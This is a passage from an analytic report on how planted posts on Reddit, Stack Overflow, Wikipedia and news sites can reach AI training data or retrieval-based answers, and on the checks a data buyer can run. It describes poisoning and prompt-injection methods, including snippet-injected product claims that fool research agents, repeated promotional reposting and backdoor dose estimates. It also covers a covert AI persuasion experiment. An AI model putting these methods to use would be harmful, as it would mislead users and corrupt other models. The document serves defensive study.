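With moderation and curation both at their middle values, the planted answer has a 3% chance of reaching the training set. Varying only moderation changes that chance from 0.6% to 5.4%, a ninefold difference. Varying only curation changes it from 0.05% to 25%, a 500-fold difference, so the buyer's filters are the unknown that matters most.

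Part of that gap comes from the choice of 0.1% as the low value. A company that pays $60 million a year for posts is unlikely to discard 99.9% of them. But if the low value were 1%, the difference would still be fiftyfold. The gap could also widen at the high end, since a buyer who trusted the platform might skip most filters, much as the Olmo 3 team did for Wikipedia. The result would then depend almost entirely on the moderators.

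The table assumes that moderators have a chance to remove a post before the buyer copies it. If the buyer stores posts the moment they arrive and never corrects its copy, moderation has no effect, and the chances become 0.1%, 6% and 50%. The middle estimate only doubles, from 3% to 6%. If the buyer paraphrased everything and planted opinions survived as often as Graf and colleagues found, the 3% would fall to about 2%.

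The two unknowns are also linked, which the table does not account for. A clear, polite answer is more likely to get past both moderators and a quality classifier, so the true figure could be above the middle of the table for a well-written advertisement and well below it for crude spam.

In this example, a planted comment that stays up on an ordinary web page has about a 4% chance of getting through extraction and Olmo 3's web filters. A licensed feed avoids the losses in extraction, so the chance would rise to 5.5% if the buyer filtered the feed just as strictly. The feed would be a much easier route than the open web only if the buyer filtered it more lightly, or if the forum's moderators were less strict than the people who run websites with comments.

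## Planted content observed on forums, question sites and in news outlets

The worked example for a licensed feed relied on a guess about how often moderators leave a planted answer up. Nobody has measured that rate directly, but platforms publish counts of what they remove, and several cases of deceptive posting are documented in enough detail to show how long the text stayed up. Only some of these cases are planted content in the strict sense. The people behind the others wanted a research result, a fee or an audience, and were not thinking about AI training. Their cases are still useful here because moderators and editors see the text and rarely know the motive.

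### Reddit's removal figures

Reddit publishes a transparency report twice a year. In the second half of 2025, users added more than 2.2 billion posts and comments, and moderators and the company removed more than 150 million, or about 7%. The share was nearly 8% in the first half, when TorrentFreak counted more than 158 million removals. Moderators, who are unpaid users, made just over 52% of the removals in the second half, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Reddit's staff and software made the rest.

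These percentages cover every reason for removing a post, including insults, off-topic questions and broken formatting rules, so they don't measure how often a moderator would recognise the Tarnbrook recommendation as an advertisement.

Copyright complaints give a better idea of what happens when someone is looking. Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* covers Reddit's newest transparency report, for the first half of 2026. Rights holders reported 465,803 items, and Reddit removed 258,855, or 55%. A film studio can recognize its own film and has a reason to search for copies. Nobody, except perhaps a rival manufacturer, has a similar reason to search for planted praise of a washer.

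Reddit said its improved automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 12 million posts and comments that users added each day in late 2025. Reddit also said users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, and it attributed the larger catch to better tools rather than more spam.

There is no figure for how much spam gets through. If the systems catch nine spam posts in ten, about 2,800 a day stay up, or a million a year. If they catch half, about nine million a year stay up. Both catch rates are assumptions, and the count of 25,000 is consistent with either.

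### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team later admitted this, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone having detected the comments. It wanted to know whether a language model could change people's minds, and told neither the users nor the moderators at the time. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that team members reviewed the comments before posting them.

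The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments. Users of this subreddit can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts received 137 of them, about one for every 13 comments. Many readers found the comments convincing, and a data buyer who used deltas or upvotes to judge quality would have ranked some of them highly.

Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts (62%), according to *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other people without telling the account's owner. The share of comments caught could be much lower, because an account may have posted for weeks before the filters acted.

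The moderators did worse than the filters, although the subreddit has strict rules, including a ban on undisclosed AI text. They found out because the researchers wrote to them as part of a planned disclosure (Ho, 2025). In late April 2025, the moderators told the subreddit's 3.8 million members. Reddit then banned every account involved, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Comments from the 13 accounts that the filters missed could have stayed up for as long as five months, enough time for several crawls or monthly copies to include them.

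There were seven times as many comments as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' training experiment. Assuming an average of 200 tokens each, the comments held about 357,000 tokens, which is within the range where that study's gibberish backdoor began to work. They wouldn't have poisoned a model, though, because they argued for many different opinions and had no common trigger or message.

That variety probably also helped them stay up, since 1,783 planted comments about one brand of washer would give moderators a name to search for. The Zurich case is therefore good evidence that fluent, on-topic AI text can survive on a well-run forum, but weaker evidence that advertising can.

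r/changemyview is also a forum that AI developers use. OpenAI has run an experiment on an offline archive of it, which the moderators considered acceptable. An archive copied between November 2024 and April 2025 could contain the Zurich comments with nothing to mark them as machine-written.

### The trade in recommendations

Companies now pay agencies to get their products into chatbots' answers. The trade calls this generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation (AEO), after search engine optimisation, the older business of pushing pages up Google's results. Much of the work is ordinary changes to a company's own website, but some agencies also write posts for Reddit. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* names RedRover, a firm that explicitly advertises brand placements on Reddit as a way to change AI search results. Profound, a marketing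 firm in this field, was valued at over a billion dollars after a funding round in February 2026.

Shanzila Ahmed's start-up, ReachLLM, sells such work. She told Bloomberg, in a report that The Star republished, that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day of their creation, and that Reddit had since taken some of them down. She said she keeps adding new posts "so that even if it gets removed, there's new content that can get cited".

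An agency that works this way can always have posts up, even if Reddit eventually removes every one. Suppose it adds ten posts a week and each lasts three days before removal. About four would be up at any moment. A developer who copies the site once a month would collect about 50 over a year, while one who stores a live feed and never deletes anything would collect all 520. This tenfold gap follows from the posting rate and lifetime, which are invented.

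Ahmed also said that some customers in niche industries had gained citations by creating and moderating their own subreddits. She acknowledged that the risk of suspension is growing. A buyer can learn nothing from the lack of removed posts on such a subreddit, because the advertiser is also the moderator.

The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because sellers were using the forum to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, which some companies sell for uses that regulators haven't approved. The ban also blocks people with honest questions about these drugs, which suggests that the moderators no longer believed they could tell them apart from sellers.

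One of the moderators later gave 404 Media an example. A user posted screenshots from a health app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After people had commented, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and deleted the thread. Nobody outside has confirmed who wrote the post, and 404 Media doesn't report how long the thread was up. A buyer who had copied the thread before the edit would have what looked like an ordinary question, without the link that suggested it was promotional.

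Moderators of r/indieheads, a large music forum, found accounts that posted almost exclusively about particular artists without disclosing that they worked for record labels. The forum now permanently bans such accounts and lets labels take part only after verification, according to *Το r/indieheads απαγορεύει labels που παριστάνουν «απλούς χρήστες» για να προωθούν καλλιτέχνες*, on the Greek music site Avopolis. One moderator was disappointed to learn how long some of the accounts had been running. The moderators didn't name the labels or say how many accounts they found.

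Moderators of both subreddits recognised a pattern across many posts, but a single post is much harder to judge. Tingwei Zhang, a Cornell University researcher who has tested planted comments in a simulation, told 404 Media that a fake restaurant recommendation is hard to tell from a real one, and that moderators cannot reasonably ban restaurant recommendations.

Moderators would thus probably miss a single answer like the Tarnbrook one, but would probably notice a thousand of them. The difficulty of planting content depends heavily on how much is needed. Moderators might not notice 250 documents planted to create a backdoor, but Graf and colleagues' lowest dose for a brand preference in their largest model was equivalent to about 10,400 short comments.

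### Reddit's steps against bots in 2026

In April 2026 Reddit introduced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, and said it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day. It also said it would ask suspicious accounts to prove that a human runs them. In June Huffman wrote that Reddit blocked up to 23 million views of spam a day and revoked nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). In July the company said it was using large language models to find coordinated fake behaviour that older systems had missed.

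These figures all come from Reddit and variously count accounts, views, votes and posts, so they can't be used to calculate what share of planted text Reddit stops. Reddit has a commercial reason both to publish large numbers and to stop fake activity properly, because it sells advertisers and data buyers on the claim that its users are real people.

The votes matter most to anyone who filters by score. A Reddit comment starts with a score of 1, so it needs only two upvotes to meet *Dolma*'s threshold of three. If all 2 million revoked votes were upvotes on comments, they could have lifted a million comments a day to that threshold. Revoking them corrects the score on Reddit, but a buyer who recorded the score earlier still has the inflated number. If the licensed feeds include the new label, buyers could use it to drop posts from permitted bots.

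### Stack Overflow

In May 2024 the software-security company Sonatype found a malicious package called pytoileur on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install code. Installing it put spyware on Windows computers and stole cryptocurrency. Sonatype then noticed that a Stack Overflow account about two days old was recommending the package to people who had asked for help with bugs. Its write-up, *PyPI crypto-stealer targets Windows users, revives malware campaign*, links to three such answers, all to questions unrelated to the package.

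Programmers had downloaded pytoileur 264 times before Sonatype reported it to PyPI, according to SoS-VO's *Sonatype Exposes Malicious PyPI Package 'Pytoileur'*. It is unknown how many of those downloads came from Stack Overflow. Sonatype's automated scanner flagged the package, and the company found the Stack Overflow answers promoting it during the investigation that followed. IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* (2024) also credits Sonatype with finding the account that posted them.

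The answers were at most about two days old when Sonatype found them. If they disappeared then, a quarterly data dump would have had roughly a 2% chance (two days out of 91) of including them, while a live feed would have delivered them within minutes. The bad advice also depended on a package that PyPI's administrators could take down, so old copies of the answers became much less dangerous once it was gone. There is no similar way to disable copies of a false claim about a product.

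The same month, after Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI, some users protested by trying to delete or overwrite their existing answers. One of them, the game developer Ben Humphries, replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. He said that moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended him for a week.

Popular answers on Stack Overflow are therefore hard to tamper with, even for the people who wrote them. This protects the most valuable part of the archive, at least against edits that look like vandalism. However, the data dumps include the revision history of each post, so a developer who trained on every stored version would pick up the protest messages too.

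New answers on Stack Overflow have less protection, and fewer people are there to check them. Users asked roughly 200,000 questions a month in the mid-2010s but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025, after many programmers had turned to chatbots. With so few honest posts arriving, a small number of planted ones would make up a larger share of the site's new text, and fewer readers would be there to vote them down. But a quiet site is a poor place to advertise, and an odd answer is easier to notice among a few thousand posts than among a few hundred thousand.

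### Wikipedia

A community of nearly 250,000 volunteers makes the quick reversals of vandalism that Carlini and colleagues measured on Wikipedia, according to the Wikimedia Foundation (2026). The foundation itself received only 953 requests to change or remove content in the first half of 2026. Its transparency report leaves out what volunteers remove, so there is no total to compare with Reddit's 150 million, although Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) indicates the scale of their policing.

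In the Zhemao hoaxes, a woman with that user name wrote more than 200 connected articles on the Chinese Wikipedia about medieval Russian history, most of it invented. The hoaxes went unnoticed for about ten years. The articles described wars, nobles and a great silver mine at Kashin, with references that looked scholarly, and she used other accounts to support her main one. In June 2022 a Chinese novelist, Yifan, who was reading about the silver mine for a book, tried to check the sources and found that they didn't support the story. Zhemao apologised, and editors blocked her accounts and deleted most of the articles.

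The quick reversals and the ten-year hoax differ because the two kinds of text face different checks. Volunteers and software patrol recent changes, so they usually reverse an insult or a deleted paragraph on the first day. An invented battle with a footnote to a Russian book has no obvious fault for them to catch. Once it drops off the list of recent changes, it stays until a reader who knows the subject looks up the book.

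Long-lived hoaxes matter far more for training data than their number suggests. An edit that lasts an hour will probably be missing from a copy of the site made at a random moment, but an article that stands for ten years is in every copy made during that time. Olmo 3's light filtering of Wikipedia wouldn't have removed a long hoax article about a silver mine, though the originals were in Chinese, so only developers who trained on Chinese text could have included them.

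Zhemao's method also took years of work, which she did for her own amusement. A company would get less from the same effort, because an article praising its washers would attract editors who look for advertising.

### News outlets

Moderators usually see a post after it has appeared, among thousands of others, and remove it if something is wrong, while an editor reads a piece before publication and can ask the writer for names, notes and photographs. But an outsider only has to convince one editor once, and the text then appears under the name of a publication that readers and data buyers trust.

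In 2025 several outlets published articles by a supposed freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard. Business Insider published two personal essays under that name in April, one about having a first child at 45 and one about working from home. In May, Wired published a story about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft. Jacob Furedi, the editor of a magazine called Dispatch, became suspicious when Blanchard offered him a story about a former mining town that he couldn't find any trace of. He told Press Gazette, a British trade publication, which reported in August that at least six outlets had removed articles by Blanchard. The articles appeared to be AI-generated, and the people quoted in some of them apparently didn't exist.

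Wired's editors became suspicious in the days after publication, when Blanchard couldn't supply ordinary payment details. They ran the story through two AI-detection tools, which both rated it as probably human, and withdrew it only after checking the facts. Wired admitted that the story hadn't been properly fact-checked before publication. The Business Insider essays stayed up for about four months, until Press Gazette asked about them. Business Insider later deleted about 40 more essays published under other suspicious names.

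Both outlets belong to groups with AI licences, Business Insider to Axel Springer and Wired to Condé Nast. Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI covers training, so the two essays were online for four months in a source that OpenAI is allowed to train on. It is not known whether OpenAI collected any of the Blanchard pieces or trained on them. The motive was probably the freelance fee, and the essays promoted nothing, but an advertiser could have promoted a product in an essay about parenting just as easily.

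A syndicated reading list from May 2025 shows how one unchecked text can reach several newspapers. The Chicago Sun-Times printed it in a summer supplement, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same material. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI and hadn't checked it. Ten of the 15 recommended books didn't exist, although most of the authors were real and well known. Readers noticed two days after the Sun-Times published the list, and the paper removed the supplement from its digital edition.

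King Features, the syndicator that supplied the supplement, is part of Hearst, which also has an agreement with OpenAI. That agreement covers Hearst's magazines and newspapers, and the public announcement doesn't mention syndicated supplements. Neither paper belongs to Hearst. The papers' editors relied on the syndicator, the syndicator relied on the writer, and neither the editors nor the syndicator looked up the titles. The case involved carelessness rather than planting, but a planter could use the same gap in checking.

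Exposing a hoax also changes what a crawler finds. The invented books made news around the world, so the web now has many more pages explaining that they are fake than copies of the original list. A model trained on those pages would probably learn the correction. This helps only with hoaxes that become famous, and a paragraph about washers is unlikely to get that much attention.

### The sample of known cases

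| Case | Amount | Time before discovery | Who found it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich comments on r/changemyview | 1,783 comments, 34 accounts | Up to about five months | The researchers disclosed it; filters had caught 21 accounts | Reddit banned all the accounts |
| App promotion on r/biohackers | One thread | Not reported | A moderator | Moderator deleted the thread |
| Record labels on r/indieheads | Not reported | Not reported, apparently long | Moderators | Permanent bans |
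| pytoileur on Stack Overflow | At least three answers | About two days | Sonatype | Sonatype reported the package to PyPI |
| Protest edits on Stack Overflow | One user's top answers | Under an hour | Moderators | Originals restored, user suspended |
| Zhemao on the Chinese Wikipedia | More than 200 articles | About ten years | A novelist | Editors deleted most articles |
| Blanchard in Business Insider | Two essays | About four months | Another editor and Press Gazette | Business Insider deleted them |
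| Invented books in the Sun-Times | Ten titles | Two days | Readers | Paper removed the supplement |

An average of these times would mean little, because the cases became known in different ways. The table omits planted text that is still up and has never been noticed, so planted text looks shorter-lived than it is. The press is also more likely to report a ten-year hoax than the many spam posts that vanish within minutes, which has the opposite effect. The table probably misses most of the shortest-lived and longest-lived cases.

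In five of the eight cases in the table, somebody outside the platform or outlet found the planted text, or the people who wrote it revealed it. Moderators caught one conspicuous thread, a pattern across many accounts, and an open protest. An advertiser who posts rarely and writes well leaves none of these signs.

To measure reliably how many planted posts survive, someone would have to plant a known number of harmless posts and count how many remain, which is close to what the Zurich team did. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called that project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", so a repeat on live forums is unlikely. Reddit could estimate this without deceiving anyone by investigating the accounts behind a random sample of year-old product recommendations. Only Reddit has the log-in records and account histories needed for this check.

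## Planted posts that reached AI products

If a chatbot repeats a forum post within hours of its publication, it must have retrieved the post rather than learned it in training. If the post is old, as in the best-known case, the chatbot could have done either.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, answers that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. Soon afterwards, the answer to a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza" suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment, and Futurism's *In Deep Dish* called the link almost certain. The comment had only eight upvotes, but that is more than *Dolma*'s vote rule requires.

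Popular Science's *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue* reports that some people blamed the glue advice on Google's decision to train on Reddit. Google gave a different explanation in *AI Overviews*, a post about the errors. It said that the feature doesn't simply generate text from training data and should show only information that top web results support. It listed the glue advice among answers that had picked up "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums".

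A later error supports Google's account, although the company had a reason to play down the role of training because it had recently announced its data licence with Reddit. 9to5Google reported that people who searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" got an AI Overview based on news stories about the original mistake. Those stories were only weeks old, too recent for the model to have learned them in training. Fortune (2024) compared the result to a feedback loop. Pages that expose a false claim also repeat it, and a retrieval system can pick up the claim without the correction.

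The glue answer therefore came from retrieval, and it was accidental, since the comment's author was joking years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. It could make these changes quickly because it didn't have to remove anything from a trained model.

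### Reddit's test post

In a 2025 suit against Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, Reddit alleges that it planted a post to catch a company copying its content. No court has yet decided whether this is true. PPC Land's *Reddit sues data scrapers and Perplexity over unauthorized content access* reports that, according to the complaint, only Google's search crawler could reach the post, yet Perplexity's AI search engine produced its contents within hours. Reddit (2025) compared the post to marked bills, the banknotes that police use to trace a thief. It argues that Perplexity or the other defendants must have copied the text from Google's results pages.

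If the allegation is true, the speed shows that this was retrieval, not training. Press coverage has blurred the distinction. Weld (2026), in *Web Scraper Seeks Toss Of Reddit Copyright Claims*, describes the alleged scraping as "for AI training". But Loeb & Loeb (2026), in *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, summarises the allegation as Perplexity adding snippets of Reddit posts to a database that it searches when it answers questions.

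Perplexity's *Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Reddit accuses the other companies of scraping Google's public pages and never alleges that Perplexity accessed Google. Perplexity describes its product as live search combined with language models, with links to the sources. SerpApi, one of the scraping firms, argues that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in most of its users' posts and that the barriers in question belong to Google.

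On 31 July 2026 the court let most of the case go ahead. It dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, along with one of its claims under federal copyright law, but kept the claims that the defendants bypassed Google's barriers and conspired to do so. Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire* reports that Perplexity said afterwards it would win. Koenig's (2026) *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* reports that in December a judge also largely refused to release Oxylabs, another scraping firm, from the case. At this stage a court asks only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so neither ruling confirms what happened to the test post.

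If Reddit is right, a planted post can reach the product of a company that has no data licence through the search results of a company that has one. Tarnbrook's recommendation could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to trace, because praise for a washer could come from many places, whereas Reddit's test post supposedly existed nowhere else.

### How often research agents repeat a planted claim

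In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often planted text changes the answers of deep-research agents, programs that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They asked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food near Austin. All three used Google's search results and GPT-4o mini. The researchers also counted the sources that OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research cited for the same questions.

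For each topic, they found the page of user-generated content that an open system retrieved most often. They then reran the questions with software that intercepted the search results. Whenever that page came up, the software added a sentence of about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract a search engine shows with each result. The sentence promoted something that doesn't exist, such as an Austin restaurant called Sol Azteca. Nothing changed on the live web, and the agents received the sentence only if their own searches found the page.

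The table classifies eight sites as user-generated, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. For each open system, more than half of the pages retrieved from these eight sites came from Reddit.

| System | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations | Runs that received the planted sentence | Reports that named the invented product | The same, among runs that received the sentence |
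|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible | 12.1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible | 0.4% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The 38% to 51% range in the paper's abstract comes from the last column and excludes runs in which the page never came up. Across all runs, a single altered page put the invented product into 22% to 37% of the reports. Altering three pages raised this to between 33% and 46%. The effect was smaller when the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets. With about 130 planted words at the end of each of three threads, 18% to 31% of the reports named the product.

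Results varied widely by topic. In runs that received the planted sentence, the systems named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. In another test with 460 questions about supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

404 Media reported that user-generated sites supplied nearly a quarter of citations, a figure that differs from the paper's and probably came from an earlier draft. OpenAI Deep Research cited these sites only three times in 748 citations, even though OpenAI has a licence for Reddit's posts. The researchers couldn't tell whether Deep Research rarely retrieved these pages, rejected them or used them without citing them.

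Real attackers' success rates might be lower or higher than these. The researchers chose topics on which people often rely on forum advice, and they didn't test whether moderators would delete the planted text. But they always put that text last, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. They also couldn't attack the two commercial systems without posting false claims on the live web, which they considered unethical.

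The researchers tested several defences. Blocking all eight sites stops the attack. They say it also makes the reports worse, although the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They suspect that the score doesn't reflect the loss of first-hand advice. They also tried software that flags text a language model finds unpredictable, but it rated real users' posts as more suspicious than the planted text, which was more fluent.

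### Why these rates don't apply to training

A search engine picks the page because it matches the question, and the agent reads the planted sentence shortly before writing its report. In the snippet tests, the planted words typically made up 0.1% to 3.1% of everything the agent received. In a training set the size of Olmo 3's, the same 13 words would be about one part in 340 billion, and no search engine would retrieve them from that set when someone asked about Mexican food in Austin.

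In the preference experiments by Graf and colleagues, a model trained on about half a million planted tokens kept only a slight preference after fine-tuning. A sentence that gets a restaurant into a third of an agent's reports would probably have no measurable effect if a model were trained on it.

The agents' rates aren't an upper limit for training, because a model's learned preference remains after the comment is deleted. The agent study can't measure that persistence, because the whole effect disappears when the sentence is removed from the search results.

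### Usernames in the vocabulary

A small group of Reddit users accidentally affected commercial models through training. On the subreddit r/counting, users count upwards together, one number per post, and had nearly reached five million after almost a decade. In early 2023 two researchers, Rumbelow and Watkins, noticed that some strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", made OpenAI's models behave oddly. When asked to repeat one, a model might dodge the request, write a different word or insult the user. Watkins then discovered that several of the strings were the usernames of r/counting posters, according to Jerz's Literacy Weblog's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023).

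The usual explanation starts with the tokenizer, which developers build before they train the model:

1. The tokenizer program goes through a sample of text and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A username that appears often enough in the sample becomes a single token.
2. The developer then trains the model on a different or more heavily filtered collection, in which the counting threads are missing or rare.
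3. Each token has its own list of numbers, which the model uses as input. Training adjusts this list mainly when the token appears in the text, so the list for the username stays close to its starting values or shrinks towards zero.
4. When a user types the name, the tokenizer turns it into that token, and the model receives an input that it has never learned to interpret.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) tested this explanation on open models by looking for tokens that seemed undertrained, judging by the model's weights, and checking whether the model could repeat them. GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text, failed to repeat 200 and 103 of the 999 tokens tested in each, including SolidGoldMagikarp. The two sizes of GPT-2 failed on 49 and 67. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built its tokenizer from the same collection they trained the model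 on, failed on only 10 of 993. These results fit the idea that the problem comes from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model.

The link to r/counting is well supported but not certain, because OpenAI hasn't published the text it used for the tokenizer. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces the names to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a ranking of its most active members. But a commenter under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* suggested the names came from a copy of the ranking on the code-sharing site GitHub. The origins of some other strange tokens are still unknown.

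OpenAI changed ChatGPT's response to these strings on 14 February 2023, but GPT-4 still misread one of the names, " davidjl", as "jndl" or "JDL". Willison notes that the matching user, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts on r/counting. Researchers are still working on ways to repair models that have already been trained, including *GlitchPatch* (2026).

This case shows that a few dedicated users can affect a commercial model without access to the developer, but it is poor evidence that Tarnbrook could do so. The counters posted more than any discreet advertiser could, and their posts left a gap in the model's vocabulary instead of planting a message. The gap probably exists partly because the developer removed most of those posts before training.

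### Has anyone poisoned a commercial model this way?

None of these cases is a confirmed, deliberate poisoning of a commercial model through a licensed platform. The table adds two cases. The start-up ReachLLM says that ChatGPT cited its promotional posts within a day, and a commenter noticed in 2023 that Bing's chatbot had information about SolidGoldMagikarp. That chatbot could search the web, so the information could have come from its training data or from a search.

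| Case | Did someone plant the text? | Route | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | No, it was a joke | Retrieval | Google's account, and the later repeat from recent news |
| Reddit's test post | Yes, according to Reddit | Retrieval, if true | One party's allegation |
| Invented products in agents' reports | Only in a simulation | Retrieval | Controlled experiment |
| ReachLLM's posts in ChatGPT | Yes, for promotion | Retrieval | The seller's account, and the speed |
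| Usernames as tokens | No | Training | Tests on open models, and matching names |
| Bing's chatbot and SolidGoldMagikarp | No | Undetermined | One user's observation |

A lack of confirmed reports would be weak evidence that no cases had happened. Researchers found a page of a crawler trap's junk by searching the public FineWeb collection, but outsiders can't search the training data of GPT or Gemini for a suspicious post. Ordinary use is also unlikely to reveal a silent backdoor or show that a preference was planted. A developer that found planted text in a licensed feed would have little reason to announce it.

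Suppose each successful poisoning had a 5% chance of becoming public. Ten successes would then produce no public report about 60% of the time. The real chance might be higher for crude sabotage that many users would notice, but it could easily be lower for a hidden backdoor.

People who publish jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules, may claim that a newer model has learned their posts, and marketing agencies may claim the same of posts about their clients' products. Both gain a reputation or customers if others believe them, so these claims need care. To support one, they would need a distinctive phrase from a dated post that the newer model reproduces with web search switched off and an older model doesn't. Even then, only the developer's records could show whether the phrase came through a licensed feed or a crawl.

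Advertisers may also have little reason to target training data. A post that an agent can find may work within a day, and its author can see the result in the chatbot's citations. Poisoning a model takes far more text and months of waiting, and the advertiser may never learn whether it worked. People who want to plant a hidden trigger do have a reason to target training, because retrieval alone can't give a model a lasting backdoor, but they are also the least likely to report their success.

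## Checks that a data buyer can run, and how well they have been tested

Outsiders would probably never hear about a successful poisoning, so the company that buys the text has to look for planted content itself. It can check posts before training or test the finished model. Checking posts can mistakenly remove honest ones, but a problem found in the finished model may require a new training run. The published tests mostly used Wikipedia edits, crawled pages or models that researchers had poisoned themselves, so their results apply only partly to a paid forum feed.

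### Waiting before use

A buyer can hold new posts for a few days and then drop any that moderators or spam filters have removed. Carlini and colleagues proposed something similar for Wikipedia's dumps. Wikipedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a set period and apply only the repairs that trusted editors made in that time, so that an attacker couldn't use the wait to alter the copy. They estimated that waiting a day would catch 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% for waiting five minutes.

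The posts that nobody ever removes matter as well, as an invented example for a forum shows. Suppose that moderators never notice a share *u* of the planted posts, and that half of the remaining ones disappear every 12 hours. The share still up after *t* hours is then

S(t) = u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/12)

| Wait before use | Planted posts left if moderators never notice 10% | If they never notice 40% | If they never notice 80% |
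|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 hours | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| 1 day | 33% | 55% | 85% |
| 3 days | 11% | 41% | 80% |
| 7 days | 10% | 40% | 80% |

On these assumptions, nearly all the benefit comes in the first three days. After that, only the posts that nobody recognises are left, so a longer wait doesn't help. Some of the University of Zurich's AI-written comments on r/changemyview belong in that group, since Reddit's filters missed 13 of the 34 accounts throughout the experiment.

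Late removals are probably more common in practice than this curve shows, because moderators sometimes uncover an old campaign and delete months of posts at once. A buyer could catch these removals by asking the platform for the current state of every stored post just before training.

A buyer that waits for moderators to act before using posts loses little useful data. It loses the posts that moderators removed for reasons other than planted content, and on Reddit all removals come to about 7% of posts and comments. A week's delay also hardly matters for a model that takes months to build. It matters much more for retrieval, where the buyer wants the newest posts, so a company that uses the feed for both would need a delayed copy for training and a live one for search.

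### Copying at random times

Carlini and colleagues also propose that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, so that nobody can time an edit to the moment of copying. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If Wikipedia spread the copying evenly over 24 hours, editors would usually remove a bad edit before the article was copied. The researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, assuming that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

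Copying a site at random times loses no useful data, but it does little to protect a forum feed. It works against text that lasts a few hours, while a Tarnbrook answer that stays up for a year will be in every copy made that year. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could pick less active articles or languages with fewer moderators. Waiting an extra week also doesn't help if nobody is checking the subreddit for planted posts.

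### Account age, votes and edits

The account names, dates and scores in a licensed feed would let a buyer write rules that are impossible for most crawled pages.

Checking account age would have worked against the malicious package on Stack Overflow, because the account that recommended it was about two days old. Filtering out new accounts also removes honest posts, and how many depends on the number of honest newcomers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are planted, and new accounts wrote half of the planted posts and 5% of the honest ones. Dropping every post from a new account would remove 50 planted posts and 495 honest ones, or about ten honest posts for each planted one. It would also miss the other 50 planted posts. Holding new accounts' posts for longer would lose fewer honest posts than dropping them.

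Votes are a weaker signal because people can fake them. Reddit says it revokes nearly 2 million votes a day, but that figure leaves out any fake votes it fails to catch. Genuine votes can mislead too, as the awards for the Zurich comments showed. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang and colleagues, studied 25 Reddit communities and found that supporters and opponents of AI use voting and reporting against each other. A low score or a removal may therefore reflect a feud rather than spam. A buyer can still use votes to discard posts that readers disliked, but a score of five is poor evidence that a recommendation is honest.

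Edit history helps with bait-and-switch posts, such as the r/biohackers thread whose author added a link to an app after people had commented. If a buyer restarts the waiting period when a post is edited, moderators get a second chance to catch it. This only works if the feed reports edits.

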